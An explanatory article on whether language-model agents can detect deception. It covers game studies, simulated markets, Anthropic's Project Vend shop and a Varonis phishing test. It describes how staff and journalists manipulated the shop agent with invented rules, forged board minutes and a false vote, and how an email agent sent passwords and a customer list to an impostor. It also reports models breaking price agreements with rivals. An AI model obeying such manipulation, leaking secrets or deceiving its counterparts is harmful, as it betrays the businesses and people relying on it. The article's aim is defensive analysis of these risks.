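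Models seem to be worse at detecting deception by other models than by people. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used GPT-4-Turbo to identify the hidden players from transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by copies of GPT-4o and 28 played by people. GPT-4-Turbo was less accurate on the models' games. The models may have been better liars, or their conversation may have been more uniform, leaving fewer differences between honest and dishonest players.

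*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games played by models in Chinese, points out that a player's role doesn't establish whether any particular statement is true. A werewolf can say true things, so a model that identifies the werewolves hasn't necessarily detected their lies. *WOLF* (2025) deals with this by recording, for each statement, whether the speaker labels it deceptive and whether the other players suspect it. The models in its games lied convincingly but were right about each other's statements only about 52% of the time. People judging strangers in the laboratory do about as badly, but the material is too different for a close comparison.

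The game Diplomacy is a harder test because the lies are mixed into long relationships. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published more than 17,000 messages from such games. The sender had marked each message as honest or not, and the recipient had marked whether they believed it. A model trained on the conversations and on the balance of power between the players predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients, who were not very good at it.

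Checking what an offer is worth can detect deception better than studying its wording. In 2025, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues extracted the deals that Diplomacy players proposed, used a program that evaluates positions to estimate what each deal was worth to each side, and combined these estimates with cues from the text. When their system flagged a message as deceptive, it was usually right, while a general language model flagged many honest messages.

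Meta's program CICERO also judged players' promises partly by their interests. In 2022 it played 40 games of online Diplomacy against people and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. A language model handled its conversations, but a separate planning program predicted what the other players would do, using both their messages and what would benefit them, so a promise carried less weight if the player would gain by breaking it. CICERO's results are evidence that a machine can do well among people who may lie to it, but they don't show that its language model could recognise a lie.

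In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft released in November 2025, language model agents shop for customers, and some businesses try to manipulate them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every form of manipulation in the test. Two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid more to sellers who claimed false credentials or popularity. The experiment had no human shoppers, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

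In Vending-Bench 2, from the start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year, and some suppliers overcharge or change the terms of a deal. Starting with $500, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average and GPT-5.1 with about $1,500. Andon Labs thought GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. The model once paid a supplier before settling the details of an order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. But the final balance also depends on pricing and stock control, so it measures resistance to deception only indirectly.

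Newer models also deceive each other in these simulations. Vending Times describes one in which they agreed on prices with competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 made the most money and broke 11 agreements. The article doesn't report how well either model anticipated being cheated.

### A shop whose customers lie

The customers in Vending-Bench are simulated, but Andon Labs has also worked on a real shop with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, in 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace chat service.

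Anthropic reports that Claudius refused requests for harmful items, but that staff talked it into many discounts and a few free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, then began offering them again within days.

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better business tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that after Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. These drops probably overstate how much better the agents resisted pressure. Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

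During a vote to name the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the claim. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the experiment had to restore Cash to the job.

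Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* then tested both versions in their newsroom. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the first version held firm until nearly 70 of them could talk to it. One journalist used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. After another cited an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging, it cut every price to zero. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

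The second version, which ran on Sonnet 4.5 and had Cash in charge, refused price cuts for a while. The journalist behind the Soviet story then sent Claudius a forged company document and fake minutes saying the board had suspended Cash's authority. Claudius passed these on to Cash, who eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

These episodes show that language models can be deceived, but nobody has reported how many attempts failed. Anthropic says the model had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude. The journalists were also trying to make the shop fail, and no human shopkeeper was tested in the same way. A new manager might well obey convincing minutes from the board, though most would probably call someone to check first.

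Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, gives a similar explanation in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. He says the biggest reason agents did worse in a real shop than in simulations was that human customers could talk to them.

### An email from the team lead

Claudius gave away snacks, but an agent that reads a company's email can give away much more. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis built such an agent on the OpenClaw platform, gave it a mailbox of realistic but invented business data, and sent it four deceptive emails. Varonis ran each test once with generic instructions and once with strict ones, which told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

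| Deceptive email | Generic instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", the team lead, urgently needs login details | Sent them | Sent them |
| Someone working from home needs the customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| A link offers a $100 gift card | Opened the page and entered invented details, then refused to continue | Blocked it |
| A fake timesheet service asks for access to the account | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access |

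The email from "Dan" came from an outside Gmail account, but the agent still searched the mailbox and sent him cloud access keys, database passwords and server logins. The customer list covered 247 companies. In the timesheet test, however, the agent worked out where the technical request led and recognised the site as suspicious.

After the first failure, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that it had broken its instructions. It could state the rule and recognise the violation but hadn't applied the rule when it mattered, which resembles the gap that Saxena and colleagues measured.

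This was a small test by Varonis, which sells protection against such attacks. The company doesn't report how many times it ran each scenario, so readers can't calculate failure rates from the table. It also didn't send the same emails to human employees. No independent group seems to have replicated the test. *Phishing the agent* (Daly, 2026) describes a test by Okta, another security vendor, that used a form on a mock website. That is a different trick, so it adds little evidence about impostors.

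### Why a plausible request works

One likely cause is that developers train these models to be helpful. They reward answers that people or other models rate highly, and most requests in training are sincere, so doing as the user asks usually earns a good rating. Anthropic suspects this training caused many of Claudius's mistakes, because the agent made business decisions like a friend who wanted to be nice. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by having a less obliging model run the same shop.

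Another cause is that a model usually can't be sure who is speaking. It sees a name in the text, but anyone can type a name. The agent in the Varonis test still had one useful cue, the outside address. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 password requests come from impostors, who always write from outside addresses, and that real colleagues send 0.5% of the other 990 from outside addresses. Then about five genuine requests and ten false ones come from outside, so about two in three outside requests are false. Natural writing doesn't help the agent tell whether "Dan" is real if an impostor can write just as naturally.

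People also remember how their colleagues normally behave. A model starts each conversation with only what its developers or its own notes supply, and a long history may exceed the amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought this might have contributed to the collapse in the newsroom.

Memory has remained a problem in a later project, a full-sized shop in San Francisco that Andon Labs opened in 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and responsibility for two human employees. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself. Nobody had deceived Luna about the policy, but an agent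 that forgets its own rules is poorly placed to dispute a customer's false account of them.

Finally, a model reads its owner's instructions, a customer's messages and any attached documents as one stream of text. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but the separation isn't as firm as the one between a bank's software and the name a customer types into a form. Attackers can exploit this by hiding hostile instructions in content the model reads. The forged minutes in the newsroom didn't need hidden instructions because they gave false evidence about who had the authority to give instructions.

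### Checks outside the model

The surest defence against "Dan" is to check his identity without relying on the model's judgement. The email system can confirm that a message came from a company account, and the agent's software can refuse to release passwords to anyone who hasn't logged in. Writing a more convincing email doesn't help an impostor pass these checks, because they don't depend on what the email says. This matters when an impostor can keep trying new stories until one works.

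An identity check doesn't help if someone has taken over Dan's real account. It would also have done little to protect Claudius, whose customers were mostly who they said they were but lied about votes, rules and board meetings.

Limiting what a request can trigger protects against more of these cases. A till that blocks sales below cost would have protected the shop from both the invented rule and the forged minutes, if Claudius couldn't change the limit. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius could see what each item had cost, but this didn't stop it from charging nothing. Varonis recommends preventing outside emails from triggering a search of the whole company's files, and requiring approval before an agent writes to a new address. These limits also make the agent less useful, because some outside requests are genuine and some new addresses belong to customers.

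Human confirmation is more flexible. A person can ring Dan, and may know that he is on holiday. But people approve things out of habit if they see too many harmless requests. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the person will see a fraud about once every five days. Confirmation is better reserved for a few dangerous actions, such as sending passwords or moving money. The reviewer also needs to see the sender's address and the original message, because an agent fooled by someone posing as Dan may describe the request as routine.

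A second model is a weaker safeguard than a person. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots. Fixed procedures helped the shop more. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and gave it a way to collect payment before ordering.

Developers can also train models on deceptive dialogues, such as ones where impostors make urgent requests or customers cite false rules. This form of adversarial training should help with tricks that resemble the examples, but new tricks may still get through, as with KataGo. Too much suspicion would also be a problem, since most people who ask for a customer list need it for their work.

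Stricter written instructions are easier to add than a check that the agent can't override, but the Varonis test suggests that they are least reliable when the stakes are highest. They stopped the gift card but made no difference to the passwords, where such a check would have been worth the inconvenience.
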